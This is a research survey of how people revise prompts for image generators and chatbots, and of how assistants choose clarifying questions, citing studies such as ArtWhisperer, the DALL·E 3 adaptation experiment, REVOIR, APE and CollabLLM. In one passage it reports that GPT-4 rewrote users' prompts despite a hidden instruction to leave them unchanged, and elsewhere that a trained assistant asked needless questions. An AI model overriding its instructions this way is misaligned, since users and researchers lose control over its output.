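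### Whether repeated revision works

Three experiments asked people to reproduce a target picture by rewriting prompts, and they seem to disagree about how much it helped.

Players of *ArtWhisperer* submitted 51,026 prompts for 191 targets and saw a similarity score out of 100 after each try. They mostly made small changes to their previous prompt. A change improved the score 48.6% of the time and left it about the same 10.2% of the time, so it must have lowered the score the remaining 41.2% of the time. The average score still rose from 51.9 to 70.3 over a session. The second figure appears to be for each player's best prompt, which would partly explain why the gain was so large when many changes lowered the score.

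In the image study by Vafa and colleagues, raters judged the fifth picture to be closer to the target than the first picture 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate for individual models ranged from 51% to 74%. In the headline study, the rate was too close to 50% to show any improvement.

Results looked better when the researchers compared each person's first attempt with their best, which scored 23% higher on DreamSim on average. But the best of several attempts tends to beat the first even if nobody learns anything. If the five pictures were random draws, the first would have a one-in-five chance of being the closest, so some later picture would beat it 80% of the time. Choosing the best attempt can also inflate the size of the gain. If scores follow a bell curve, a fifth try that beats the first 62% of the time is about 0.4 standard deviations better on average,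 while the best of five tries that don't improve at all is nearly 1.2 standard deviations better than the first.

To estimate how much of the users' improvement luck could account for, Vafa and colleagues had a language model write variations of each user's first prompt without access to the target or any of the generated pictures. When the model had as many tries as the users, its best variations achieved 52% of the human improvement. With twenty tries, the best achieved 87%.

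In the same number of tries, the blind model improved about half as much as people did by looking at the target and thinking about it. So variety alone can produce that much improvement, but people were probably also learning something. Some of the blind model's gain may have come from the fresh noise in each attempt rather than from the new wording. Running the first prompt five times unchanged would have shown how much the noise contributed.

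Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They had 20 students use Stable Diffusion 3 to make ten attempts at each of ten targets, then rank the ten pictures for each target by how closely they matched it. Of 150 top-ranked pictures, 44 came from the tenth attempt and 21 from the ninth. If revising had made no difference, about 15 would have come from each attempt.

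Similarity scores changed significantly over the first six attempts and then levelled off. The paper is inconsistent about whether a lower score is better, so the rankings are clearer evidence. But the rankings may overstate how good the last attempt was, since it came first twice as often as the ninth even though the scores had stabilised by then. The students may have saved their best ideas for the end or favoured the picture they finished on.

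| Study | Starting noise | Comparison | Result | If revising had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ArtWhisperer* | Fixed, chosen to suit the target | Each picture with the previous one | 48.6% better, 41.2% worse | Equal shares |
| Vafa and colleagues | New each time | Fifth picture with the first | Fifth closer 62% of the time | 50% |
| Trinh and colleagues | Same as the target's | All ten pictures | Tenth ranked top 29% of the time | 10% |

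The results are fairly compatible when compared against the right baseline. Each revision is slightly more likely to help than to hurt, and the gains add up more over ten tries than over five.

The random noise, which is set by a seed, also matters. Trinh and colleagues used the same seed for targets and attempts, so the right words would have reproduced the target exactly. For each *ArtWhisperer* target, the researchers tried 50 seeds with the original prompt or caption and kept the one that gave the closest picture. A fixed seed makes it easier to learn from a mistake. Participants in the study by Vafa and colleagues couldn't tell whether a bad picture came from their wording or from the noise.

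Trinh and colleagues gave 20 students a similarity score as extra feedback on half the targets and found no significant difference, though a study that small could have missed a modest one. When GPT-4 played *ArtWhisperer* and received its pictures and scores after each try, it kept improving for about 15 rounds and used the feedback better than the human players did. The version of Gemini in the same test, which had no training in multi-turn conversation, didn't improve.

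A revision can easily make the result worse, so users should keep their earlier attempts and work from the best one so far, which may not be the latest.

### Adapting to a better model

People also have to adjust when the model changes. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports the DALL·E experiment that MIT Sloan describes. The analysis covers 1,893 people who each tried at least ten times to reproduce one of 15 pictures from business, graphic design and architectural photography. Participants earned $4, plus another $8 if their best picture was in the top fifth.

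The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups without telling them which. One group used DALL·E 2. Another used DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt as written. The third used DALL·E 3 in its normal mode, in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before the image model received it, and the user never saw the new version.

To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers generated ten pictures from every prompt and averaged their CLIP similarity to the target. Without rewriting, DALL·E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL·E 2 users, a reliable but modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so they seem to have been adding description rather than padding.

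Some of the gain came from the better model and some from the different prompts. To separate the two, Jahani and colleagues replayed the prompts, running those written for each model on the other one as well. If Q(model, prompts) is the average similarity, the total gain is

[Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)].

The first bracket is the gain from running the DALL·E 2 users' prompts on DALL·E 3, which was 0.0084, or 51% of the total. The second is the further gain from using prompts that people wrote while using DALL·E 3. It was 0.0079, which the paper rounds to 48% of the total in one place and 49% in another.

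The even split depends on the order of the steps. On DALL·E 2, the DALL·E 3 users' prompts scored only 0.0020 higher than the prompts written for DALL·E 2, which is not a significant difference. Counting the change of prompts first would therefore attribute nearly all the gain to the model. The longer prompts helped only with a model that could follow them, and a user who kept the old prompts after upgrading would have missed about half the gain.

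This adaptation didn't require special talent. The better model helped weaker participants most, but the benefit of adapting prompts did not differ significantly across skill levels.

### When software rewrites the prompt

Hidden rewriting removed 58% of the gain from DALL·E 3 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). Participants in the rewriting group still beat the DALL·E 2 users, but only by 0.0069. Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. The true loss may be larger, because GPT-4 sometimes rewrote the comparison group's prompts too, despite being told to leave them alone.

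Rewriting also makes it harder to learn from a result. If the jazz client deletes "festival" and GPT-4 puts a crowd back in, the client will wrongly conclude that the word made no difference.

Yet automatic rewriting can work well. *RePrompt* (Wang, Shen and Lim, 2023) used software to edit descriptions of emotional situations, such as a best friend leaving to study abroad, so that DALL·E 2 would convey the feeling better. The software adjusted simple features of the text, such as the number of nouns and how concrete they were. In a study with 197 people, the edited prompts produced more expressive pictures, especially for negative emotions. Hu and colleagues also found that rewriting more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's strict score on very hard prompts.

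The difference comes mostly from the goals. Many pictures could convey sadness at losing a friend, and Hu and colleagues' prompts gave the rewriter all the requirements in text. In the reproduction task, only the user could see the target, so any detail GPT-4 added was a guess. Letting users see and correct the rewritten prompt could probably keep much of the benefit with less risk.

### Requests spread over a conversation

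With a chatbot, people usually revise by sending another message. The model then has to combine everything they have said so far, including remarks that no longer apply.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* compared giving models a complete request with revealing it over several messages. In one example, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. In the conversational version, a simulated user first asked how long it would take to be ready for the snowball fight, then supplied the facts one message at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower in the conversational version. When models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they scored about 95% as well as with the original request, so splitting the request did little harm by itself.

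The models kept most of their ability. Over ten runs of each task, scores at the 90th percentile fell by 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, so the same conversation could go well or very badly. Models tended to answer too early, assume missing details and then build on their own mistakes. Long replies made this worse by mixing the model's assumptions with the user's requirements.

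*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this explanation. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of tasks with its own earlier replies in the conversation and 90% without them.

Newer models do better, at least in some tests. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, wrote conversations that led up to problems with known answers. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, change that to Brooklyn, mention being vegan and then decide to book a table. Each conversation ended at the original problem, so the original answer still applied. The table shows the percentage that GPT 5.5 got right when each kind of change happened twice.

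| What the user did | School maths | Database queries | Search | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the whole request at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Revealed details gradually | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Changed details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switched to a related task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All of these | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Changing a detail, the most ordinary kind of revision, reduced GPT 5.5's performance very little. Its apparent gain in fixing software amounts to two tasks out of 50. Switching tasks reduced its performance more in maths and database queries, and gradual disclosure reduced it sharply in search. With all the changes combined, most of the other eight models declined more than GPT 5.5 in search and fixing software, but less in maths and database queries.

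*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, average accuracy was 91.7% when the user gave the whole task at once and 55.4% when the same information arrived over several turns.

They then tested what happens when users change their minds. In one example, a user buying four bags suggests buying two instead, then decides against it. This leaves the correct answer unchanged, but rejected suggestions like this lowered accuracy by a further 8.1 points, compared with 5.6 for accepted changes. About 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected content.

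It isn't clear why the losses are so much larger than those Tack and colleagues report. The two groups used different tasks and mostly different models. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on split-up database tasks, despite differing in size and overall ability. That looks more like a limit in the test than a separate failure of memory in each model. On programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna dropped only from 96% to 93%.

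Other 2026 results fall between the two. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models that looked up documents before answering. When a question arrived in pieces, answers were 11.7% worse on average even if the search used all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% worse if it used only the latest one. *SEQUOR* (2026), which tests whether models keep to a user's instructions, reports a 27% average drop from the first turn to the last when users added or replaced instructions at arbitrary points.

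Training can remove much of this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) had models teach themselves to handle requests split across several messages, and this recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance. Chen and colleagues trained models to answer a meandering conversation as they would a clear statement of the final request, which raised accuracy by 10.8 points on average.

Restating the request also helps. When Tack and colleagues repeated the user's full current request at every turn, GPT 5.5's score on database queries after a change of task rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored with a single message. Starting a new conversation may help more. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* reports that GPT-4o, tested on four kinds of task, scored 76.6 when the user listed every requirement at the end of a long conversation and 90.9 when the same list began a new one.

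Starting a new conversation removes rejected ideas and faulty attempts, but it also discards the current draft, and a new draft could lose details that were already right. A user who likes most of the draft can paste it into the new conversation with an updated list of requirements.

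## How an assistant chooses which question to ask

To revise a request, users first have to notice what was missing from it. When the assistant asks a clarifying question, it names the missing detail, and the user only has to fill it in. But nearly every request leaves out more details than anyone would want to be asked about, so the assistant has to choose which ones to ask about.

### What an answer is worth

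Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how to put a price on a question. The *value of information* is how much better the expected outcome becomes once the question has an answer. If r(x) is how well output x would serve the user, the value of asking question q is

V(q) = E_a[ max_x E(r(x) | a) ] − max_x E(r(x)),

where a is the user's answer and E is an average over whatever the assistant doesn't know, with likelier possibilities counting for more. The second term is the expected result of acting now, when the assistant makes whichever output looks best on present knowledge. For the first term, the assistant considers each answer the user might give, works out the best output for that answer, and averages the results.

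Pranav M R and colleagues start from this formula, and their picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue illustrates it. Suppose the right wood for the table is worth 10 points to the user and the right food is worth 2. Each has four equally likely options, and asking a question subtracts 2 points for the user's time and trouble. An assistant that draws the picture without asking has a one-in-four chance of getting each detail right, so its expected score is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.

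| What the assistant does | Expected score before cost | Gain from asking | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws at once | 3.0 | | |
| Asks about the wood | 10.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Asks about the food | 4.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Only the question about the wood is worth asking. For a cookbook, the points might well be reversed, which would also reverse the choice of question.

When a detail stands alone like this, the gain from asking about it is what the detail is worth times the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong. For the wood, that is 10 × 3/4 = 7.5 points. If nine out of ten catalogue clients wanted oak, the gain would be 1 point, and the assistant should draw an oak table without asking.

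The user also has to be able to answer. If there were only a one-in-five chance that the client knew which wood they wanted, the expected gain would fall from 7.5 to 1.5, less than the cost of asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on assistants that write software, treats this as a separate requirement from relevance to the task. The researchers trained a small model to ask questions that affect the result and that a user could realistically answer. It matched GPT-5's performance with 41% fewer questions, though only in a single exchange with the user.

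Many systems use a simpler measure, *information gain*, which is how much an answer reduces the assistant's uncertainty, regardless of what the answer will be used for. In the breakfast example, the wood and the food each have four equally likely options, so either answer provides two bits and the two questions score the same.

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) applies this measure to general requests such as "Give me some gift ideas". Several language models answer the same request, and the system groups their answers by meaning. If the answers fall into many groups, the request is probably ambiguous. For each possible question, the system makes up a plausible reply from the user, has the models answer again, and measures how much their disagreement has shrunk. It keeps the question that reduces disagreement most and uses the results to train a single model. This method doesn't require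 anyone to specify how much each detail matters, but the models may disagree most about something the user doesn't care about.

Questions can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose the catalogue can use the picture only if both the wood and the style of the table are right, with four equally likely options for each. The chance of guessing both is 1 in 16, so drawing without asking is worth 0.625 points. One answer raises this to 2.5, a gain of 1.875, which is less than the penalty for asking. Two answers raise it to 10, a gain of 9.375 for a penalty of 4, but an assistant that looks only one question ahead would ask neither question.

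### From principles to trained questioners

The formula needs numbers an assistant doesn't have: how likely each intent is, how the user would answer, and what each output would be worth to them. Much of the research since then has tried to find substitutes for these numbers.

In 1999, Eric Horvitz published principles for *mixed-initiative* interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the next step. Pranav M R and colleagues write that these principles included allowing for uncertainty about the user's goals and using dialogue to resolve the most important uncertainties, while considering the burden of asking. Software at the time could mostly ask only questions its designers had foreseen.

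Language models removed that restriction. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) instructed GPT-4 to ask users informative questions that were easy to answer. Their method, GATE, had three versions: one asked open-ended questions, one asked yes-or-no questions, and one made up borderline cases for the user to judge. Each of the 388 participants spent five minutes using GATE, or an alternative such as writing a prompt, to explain which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Each participant and the model then judged new cases separately, and the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the participant's answers.

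The yes-or-no version did better than user-written prompts on all three subjects, although the study was too small to be sure about the bread. The other two versions had more mixed results. Participants found GATE no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Asking about a borderline case can expose a mistake like that, whereas a model given only the written prompt will apply the rule as written.

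GATE lets GPT-4 choose each question and keeps no explicit record of what is still uncertain. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) adds such a record, called a *belief graph*. It lists the things in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them, with probabilities attached. For the illustrator's cat, the graph might link a cat to a newspaper by "is reading" and give its breed as 40% tabby, 20% Persian and 40% something else. After each answer, one language model summarises the exchange, another merges the summary into the prompt, and the system derives a new graph from the merged text. The user can edit the graph directly. The researchers still wrote the rules for choosing questions by hand, such as avoiding repetition.

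In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model to ask better questions instead of instructing it to. Training takes many thousands of conversations, so they used a *simulated user*, a language model playing a made-up person such as the owner of a small bistro in Brooklyn. GPT-4, which could see the person's description, wrote an ideal response to each request. The smaller model being trained, which couldn't see the description, held ten conversations about the request, asking up to three questions in each. The researchers picked the conversation that made the ideal response most probable and trained the smaller model on its questions.

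After two rounds of training, the model gave responses that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks. The best result fell to 65% or 62% when a different language model played the user, so the questions were partly suited to the original simulated user. A version trained only on questions got worse because it lost the ability to respond and kept asking questions. The researchers prevented this by also training the model on its own responses at the end of each conversation.

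The probability of one ideal response is a rather crude measure of success, because the bistro owner might be equally happy with several very different answers.

### Working out the value during the conversation

An assistant can also estimate the value of information directly, without training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called REVOIR. A language model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far. For each possible question, the system draws a hypothesis according to the weights and has a language model answer as a user with that intent would. It then updates the weights given the answer and scores the best action it could take next. The average score over several draws estimates the first term in the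 formula.

REVOIR subtracts the effort of reading and answering a question from the benefit of asking it, and asks only if the result is better than acting at once. The comparison can also include the chance that the user will correct a wrong result, because a correction supplies information too. When corrections took little effort, REVOIR often calculated that a question would add nothing, and acted first.

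In a test on planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did slightly better than a version that always asked. But the users were language models, and another language model supplied the rewards in the calculation. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so in principle it could miss a pair of questions like those about the wood and the style of the table. It also has to simulate many answers at every turn, which takes a lot of computation before the user sees anything.

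### Training on hidden details

Pranav M R and colleagues also used training, but with a checklist instead of an ideal response. A language model split each long description of a photograph into 20 to 45 details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each one. The researchers then left up to 15 details out of the request and were more likely to omit important ones.

One request described a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. The eight hidden details included the black horse and buggy on the sign, the direction they faced and the blue sky behind.

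The assistant, an open model called Qwen3-8B, saw only the request. A simulated user saw the full description, with instructions to answer only what the assistant asked, one detail at a time. If the description didn't cover a question, the simulated user said it had no preference. When the questions ended, the assistant wrote a full description of the picture, and another language model checked it for each hidden detail. The reward was the share of hidden details in that description, so an assistant that recovered six of the eight details about the sign would score 0.75.

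During training, the assistant held 32 conversations about each request, and the software compared each conversation's score with the average of all 32. If the average was 0.5, a conversation that scored 0.75 was above it, so the training made the assistant more likely to ask and write the same things again. A detail that was easy to guess from the request turned up in most of the 32 descriptions, so it also raised the average and did little to lift any one conversation above it.

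The reward comes only at the end, which avoids the problem of looking only one question ahead. If a question helps only in combination with a later one, both can still earn credit. Over a conversation, the values of the individual questions add up to the expected final result minus what the assistant could have achieved from the request alone. Rewarding the final result is therefore close to rewarding the total value of information, as long as the assistant uses the answers well.

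The reward gives one point for every hidden detail, regardless of how much it matters to a particular user, so the wood of the breakfast table would count as much as the food. The researchers also scored the results with importance weights from a language model, and this changed almost nothing. But the model assigned those weights from the description alone, without knowing what anyone wanted the picture for. The furniture catalogue example explains the theory well, but the experiment didn't test a case like it.

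The table shows the percentage of hidden details that each assistant recovered on 78 new photographs.

| Assistant | No questions | One question per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8 | 27.7 |
| Trained with users who answered everything | 13.6 | 78.2 |
| Trained with users who might stop early | 18.2 | 76.4 |

Without questions, the first two assistants both recovered about 14%, so training had hardly improved the guessing. With questions, the untrained assistant gained only 13 percentage points and the trained one gained about 65. When the assistants could decide when to stop asking, the trained ones still did much better than the untrained one, but they tended to stop too soon and recovered 7 to 13 points less than with a fixed number of questions.

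The third assistant had trained with simulated users who could lose patience at any point, to teach it to ask its best questions first. This training seems not to have worked. With impatient simulated users, the assistant recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the one trained with patient users.

### How far a simulated user resembles a real one

An assistant trained with a simulated user may learn to exploit the simulator's patterns of response. For instance, a simulator that reveals all its information at once would reward vague questions that a real person might find hard to answer.

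Pranav M R and colleagues checked for this by having a language model examine 667 answers to the assistant trained with patient users. The simulator volunteered only 1% of the hidden details in those answers. The assistant had asked for 18% of them specifically and for 81% by topic, for example by asking about the background instead of the colour of the sky. The assistant therefore got most of its results by asking, though the simulator helped somewhat by giving two or more hidden details in 31% of the answers, despite the instruction to give one at a time.

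A language model can probably stand in for a person better on some subjects than on others. Li and colleagues tried replacing their GATE participants with GPT-4 playing different people. It reproduced the human results well for articles and email addresses, but not for the ethics of stealing bread.

### Trying the trained assistant on people

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the assistant trained with patient users in a preregistered study, meaning they published their plan in advance. The results cover 456 rounds from 76 people, who each did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. In each round, participants saw a photograph, wrote a prompt for it and answered up to 15 questions, one at a time. They could stop whenever they liked, and the system generated a picture only after the questions ended. Participants were told they would get a bonus for close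 matches.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Words in all questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in picture similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row shows how much more similar the final picture was to the photograph than the one the participant's first prompt would have produced, as scored by software. The gain with the trained assistant was nearly twice as large, and all the other comparisons of text and pictures favoured it. Both gains are small in absolute terms. One likely reason is that the first prompts were already detailed, with a median length of 74 words.

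The advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions. When they answered one or none, the assistants did not differ significantly, which again suggests that the questions produced the advantage.

Participants answered fewer questions, but the questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer. The training explains this fairly well, since it limited the number of questions but did not penalize their length. The untrained assistant often asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statue was Greek or Roman in style. The trained one tended to ask what the background or the scene should include, which let people supply several details at once. GATE had its most consistent results with yes-or-no questions, but its limit was five minutes rather than a number of questions, so short questions used relatively little of it.

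It is unclear whether the trained assistant took participants less effort to use. Rounds were 94 seconds shorter on average, but some of the difference may have been waiting time, because the untrained assistant produced about twice as much text per round, most of it reasoning that participants never saw. The researchers didn't ask participants how tiring they found the questions. They suspect people stopped earlier because they felt they had said enough, though some may have stopped because each question took more effort to answer.

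Participants also had the photograph in front of them, so they could answer nearly any question by looking. A client with a half-formed idea would find "What should the background include?" much harder to answer. The study used one small model and compared it only with its untrained version, so it doesn't show how the training compares with other ways of choosing questions, or whether a stronger model would need the training. Software produced the similarity scores, and nobody rated how happy they would have been with the picture.

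### Questions with pictures for answers

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* presents APE, a system that tries to make questions easier to answer for people who can't describe what they want. If the user types "an app icon for hiking", APE asks what the main visual element should be and shows pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. The user clicks on one or chooses "Other" and types an answer.

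APE keeps a list of the features the user has settled so far, such as "main element: mountain". A language model suggests other features that might matter for this kind of picture, then writes several complete briefs that fit the list. APE uses these briefs to estimate what the user wants. If half of them call for a flat, simple style, APE gives that style a probability of 50%.

To choose the next question, APE scores each unsettled feature by

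α × H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i, and α is an estimate of how much the feature affects whether the picture will suit the user. H is the *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all the options are equally likely. In the breakfast example, the wood would score 10 × 2 = 20 and the food 2 × 2 = 4, so APE would ask about the wood, which is also the question with the higher value of information.

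The two rules can rank questions differently. Suppose two features have an equal weight of 10. The first has two equally likely options. The second has one option with a probability of 70% and three others with 10% each. The entropy is 1 bit for the first feature and about 1.36 bits for the second, so APE would ask about the second. But the best guess would be wrong 50% of the time for the first and only 30% of the time for the second, so the value of information is 5 points for the first question and 3 for the second. APE's formula also has no cost term, so it ranks questions without determining when to stop asking, which is left to the user.

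APE generates the pictures for a question with the same seed and settings, changing only the part of the prompt that concerns the feature. This avoids much of the confusion of choosing among pictures that differ in many ways at once. The user can see and edit the list of features at any time. When the user asks for the finished picture, a language model writes guidelines for prompting the particular image generator, then follows them to turn the list into a full prompt. In one session, a 21-word request for a bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed grew into a 160-word prompt over six pictures.

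In the human study, 128 people each had up to 15 minutes to make a picture of their own idea for a task such as a poster, a logo or a room. Half used APE, and the other half wrote and revised prompts themselves. Each person used only one system, so nobody could carry ideas from one to the other.

Afterwards, participants rated four things from 1 to 7. Three ratings, based on the gaps that Subramonyam and colleagues describe, covered whether the system helped them see what it could do, tell it what they wanted and judge the result against a clear idea. The fourth was an overall rating. The total averaged 21.84 with APE, 19.8% higher than the 18.23 without it. The researchers call this a gain in perceived alignment, but the ratings measure how well people felt the system supported them, which isn't quite the same as how closely the picture matched their idea.

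APE users generated 4.88 pictures on average before they were satisfied, compared with 8.06 for the other group. They also answered ten or eleven questions each, most of which came with several pictures, so they didn't necessarily see fewer pictures overall. Even so, the workload they reported didn't differ significantly from the other group's. They rated only 53% of the questions as useful, and some wanted a way to skip questions or go back.

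Participants in this study had no fixed target, and some discovered preferences along the way. One said that a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that." Such questions may help people who haven't yet decided what they want, but this doesn't fit the theory behind APE, which assumes that the preference already exists and the question uncovers it. Offering four lighting options might just as well create a preference for one of them. Li and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing the later judgements of people who had answered GATE's questions with those of people who had written prompts, and found none. However, their participants were judging articles, email addresses and the theft of bread rather than inventing a picture.

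The human study can't show whether APE's rule for choosing questions matters, because the other group got no questions. A test with simulated users also compared APE with a language model that chose questions without the rule. On 29 professional design tasks, one measure of similarity to the target picture was 0.471 with the original prompts, 0.596 with the language model's own choice of questions and 0.613 with APE's. Nearly all the improvement came from asking sensible questions, and the difference between the two ways of choosing them was well within the margin of error.

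## When clarifying questions help and when they do not

An assistant that notices a missing detail can ask about it, show the user a draft based on a guess, or act on the guess immediately. Suppose a travel assistant doesn't know whether its user wants to fly home from a conference on Friday evening or Saturday morning. Friday seems more likely, but there is a 30% chance that the user wants Saturday.

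By the value-of-information formula, a question is worth asking only if it saves more on average than it costs to interrupt the user.

Suppose an assistant has a 30% chance of guessing a user's travel day wrong. The user knows which day they want, but being interrupted by a question costs them the equivalent of 50p. If the assistant is only drafting an itinerary, correcting the day might cost £1, so asking saves 30p on average and isn't worth the interruption. If the assistant is about to buy a ticket that it can't change, and a replacement costs £200, asking saves £60 on average and is worth it.

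But the user may be waiting for a client to confirm a Saturday meeting. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the user knows the answer, asking saves £6 on average and leaves an expected loss of £54. The assistant would do better to pay £25 extra for a changeable ticket.

A fifth question also annoys people more than a first. A wrong guess does more harm when the user is unlikely to notice it. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where mistakes are hard to see. A user describes a business problem, such as planning a courier's route, and a language model turns it into a mathematical problem for other software to solve. If the user doesn't say whether the courier must return to the starting point and the model silently assumes so, the software may find the best answer to the wrong problem. The researchers found that strong models often made such assumptions,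 or declared themselves ready while important facts were missing.

They count a request as complete if every plausible way of filling the gaps leads to the same mathematical problem. A factory with 15,000 production hours obviously can't use more than that, so there is no need to ask. But a demand for 1,000 units leaves open whether the factory must meet it all on time or can deliver some late. In their test of 100 problems, they hid 178 facts and graded them by how much a wrong guess would matter. For 75 of the facts, a wrong guess could change the problem itself, as with the courier's return. For 83, it could make the problem materially wrong, and the other 20 were minor.

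An assistant also has to estimate how likely its guess is to be wrong, and it can be overconfident. CLAIM, a system by Yang and colleagues, looks for disagreement among several models' answers. But models sometimes give many different answers when a reasonable assumption would do, and sometimes all give the same answer when the request is missing something essential. The second case seems more worrying because different models have such similar defaults. Yang and colleagues therefore have another model read the request itself and judge whether it is complete, and a further model settles any conflict.

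### Why models seldom ask

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that preference training discourages models from asking clarifying questions. Raters usually compare two replies to the same message without seeing what happens next. If the message is about football, a full answer about soccer looks more useful to a rater with soccer in mind than a question about which sport the user means.

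The researchers judged each reply by the final answers it led to. When the model asked a clarifying question, simulated users with different interpretations of the request answered it and then saw the model's final answer. Training favoured the reply that gave the most users what they wanted. Ties went to the direct answer so that the model wouldn't learn to ask needlessly.

The test used 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. Answers were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the expected answers and adds fewer wrong ones. Three small models that always asked a clarifying question scored 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 after training with a reward model built from votes on single replies. Training on later turns raised those scores to 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9.

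Teaching a model when not to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask a clarifying question or answer directly answered 44% of the questions directly and scored 24.3. Picking the same share at random scored 23.4, and always asking scored 32.8.

These results probably overstate the benefit of asking, because GPT-4 played the users and could see the expected answer. The researchers rejected any reply that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it. Such hints may partly explain why asking also helped Llama 2 with unambiguous questions, where it scored 38.3 with asking and 25.4 when answering directly. A real person with a factual question doesn't know the answer and can't give such hints.

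Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied a similar idea to longer conversations. For each reply the model might give, their software simulates the next few turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and scores the resulting conversation as

task success + engagement − length penalty.

Another language model scores engagement. The penalty grows with the amount of text in the conversation, up to a limit. The reply's reward is the average score over several simulated continuations.

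In one example, a user wanted a program to split a text file into words. One reply was a program that also converted the text to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another reply asked what the user wanted. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program, but the question scored much higher on the new reward because the conversation that followed it ended with correct code.

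Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants. These were Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model), the same model instructed to ask questions, and a version with the new training. People who used the trained version were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original and spent 10.4% less time. They also spent 15.6% less time than those who used the instructed version, which one participant said "asked me the same questions over and over."

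Some people similarly complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given. The study also required at least eight exchanges, even if someone would have accepted the first draft. This requirement probably suited an assistant that kept the conversation going.

The trained model was also less selective. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones and 28% of the clear ones, while GPT-4o asked on 15% and 4%. If one request in ten were ambiguous and both kinds of mistake mattered equally, GPT-4o would be right about whether to ask 88% of the time and the trained model 70%. Both models are now old, but a developer who trains a model to ask more still has to watch for needless questions.

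### Impatient users and changing goals

Most tests of clarifying questions assume that the user has unlimited patience and a fixed goal. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions in its benchmark, Drift-Bench++. An agent starts from a faulty request and has to buy a product in a simulated online shop or handle a customer's order or flight booking. In one case, the shopper wants black wide-leg jeans in a certain size for under $20, but says only that they should fit the budget. The request as written matches 25 products, but only 14 match what the shopper wants.

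The default user starts with ten points of patience. Each question uses two and each rejected proposal uses four. When too few points remain for another step, the agent has to make one last attempt. An agent that never asks therefore gets three attempts, and an agent that asks two questions gets two.

The user may also change goals without saying so, by adding, dropping or replacing a requirement or by switching to a different task. Some changes become possible as the user's patience runs down, and a question can trigger one by making the user reconsider. A shopper might answer a question about colour truthfully and then immediately change their mind, leaving the agent with outdated information. The user's later replies and their verdict on any purchase reflect the new goal. Asking can make a change happen sooner but can't raise the maximum number of changes, which keeps the comparison fair.

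The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed when they all ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| How the agent works | Online shopping | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Asks when the request seems unclear | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
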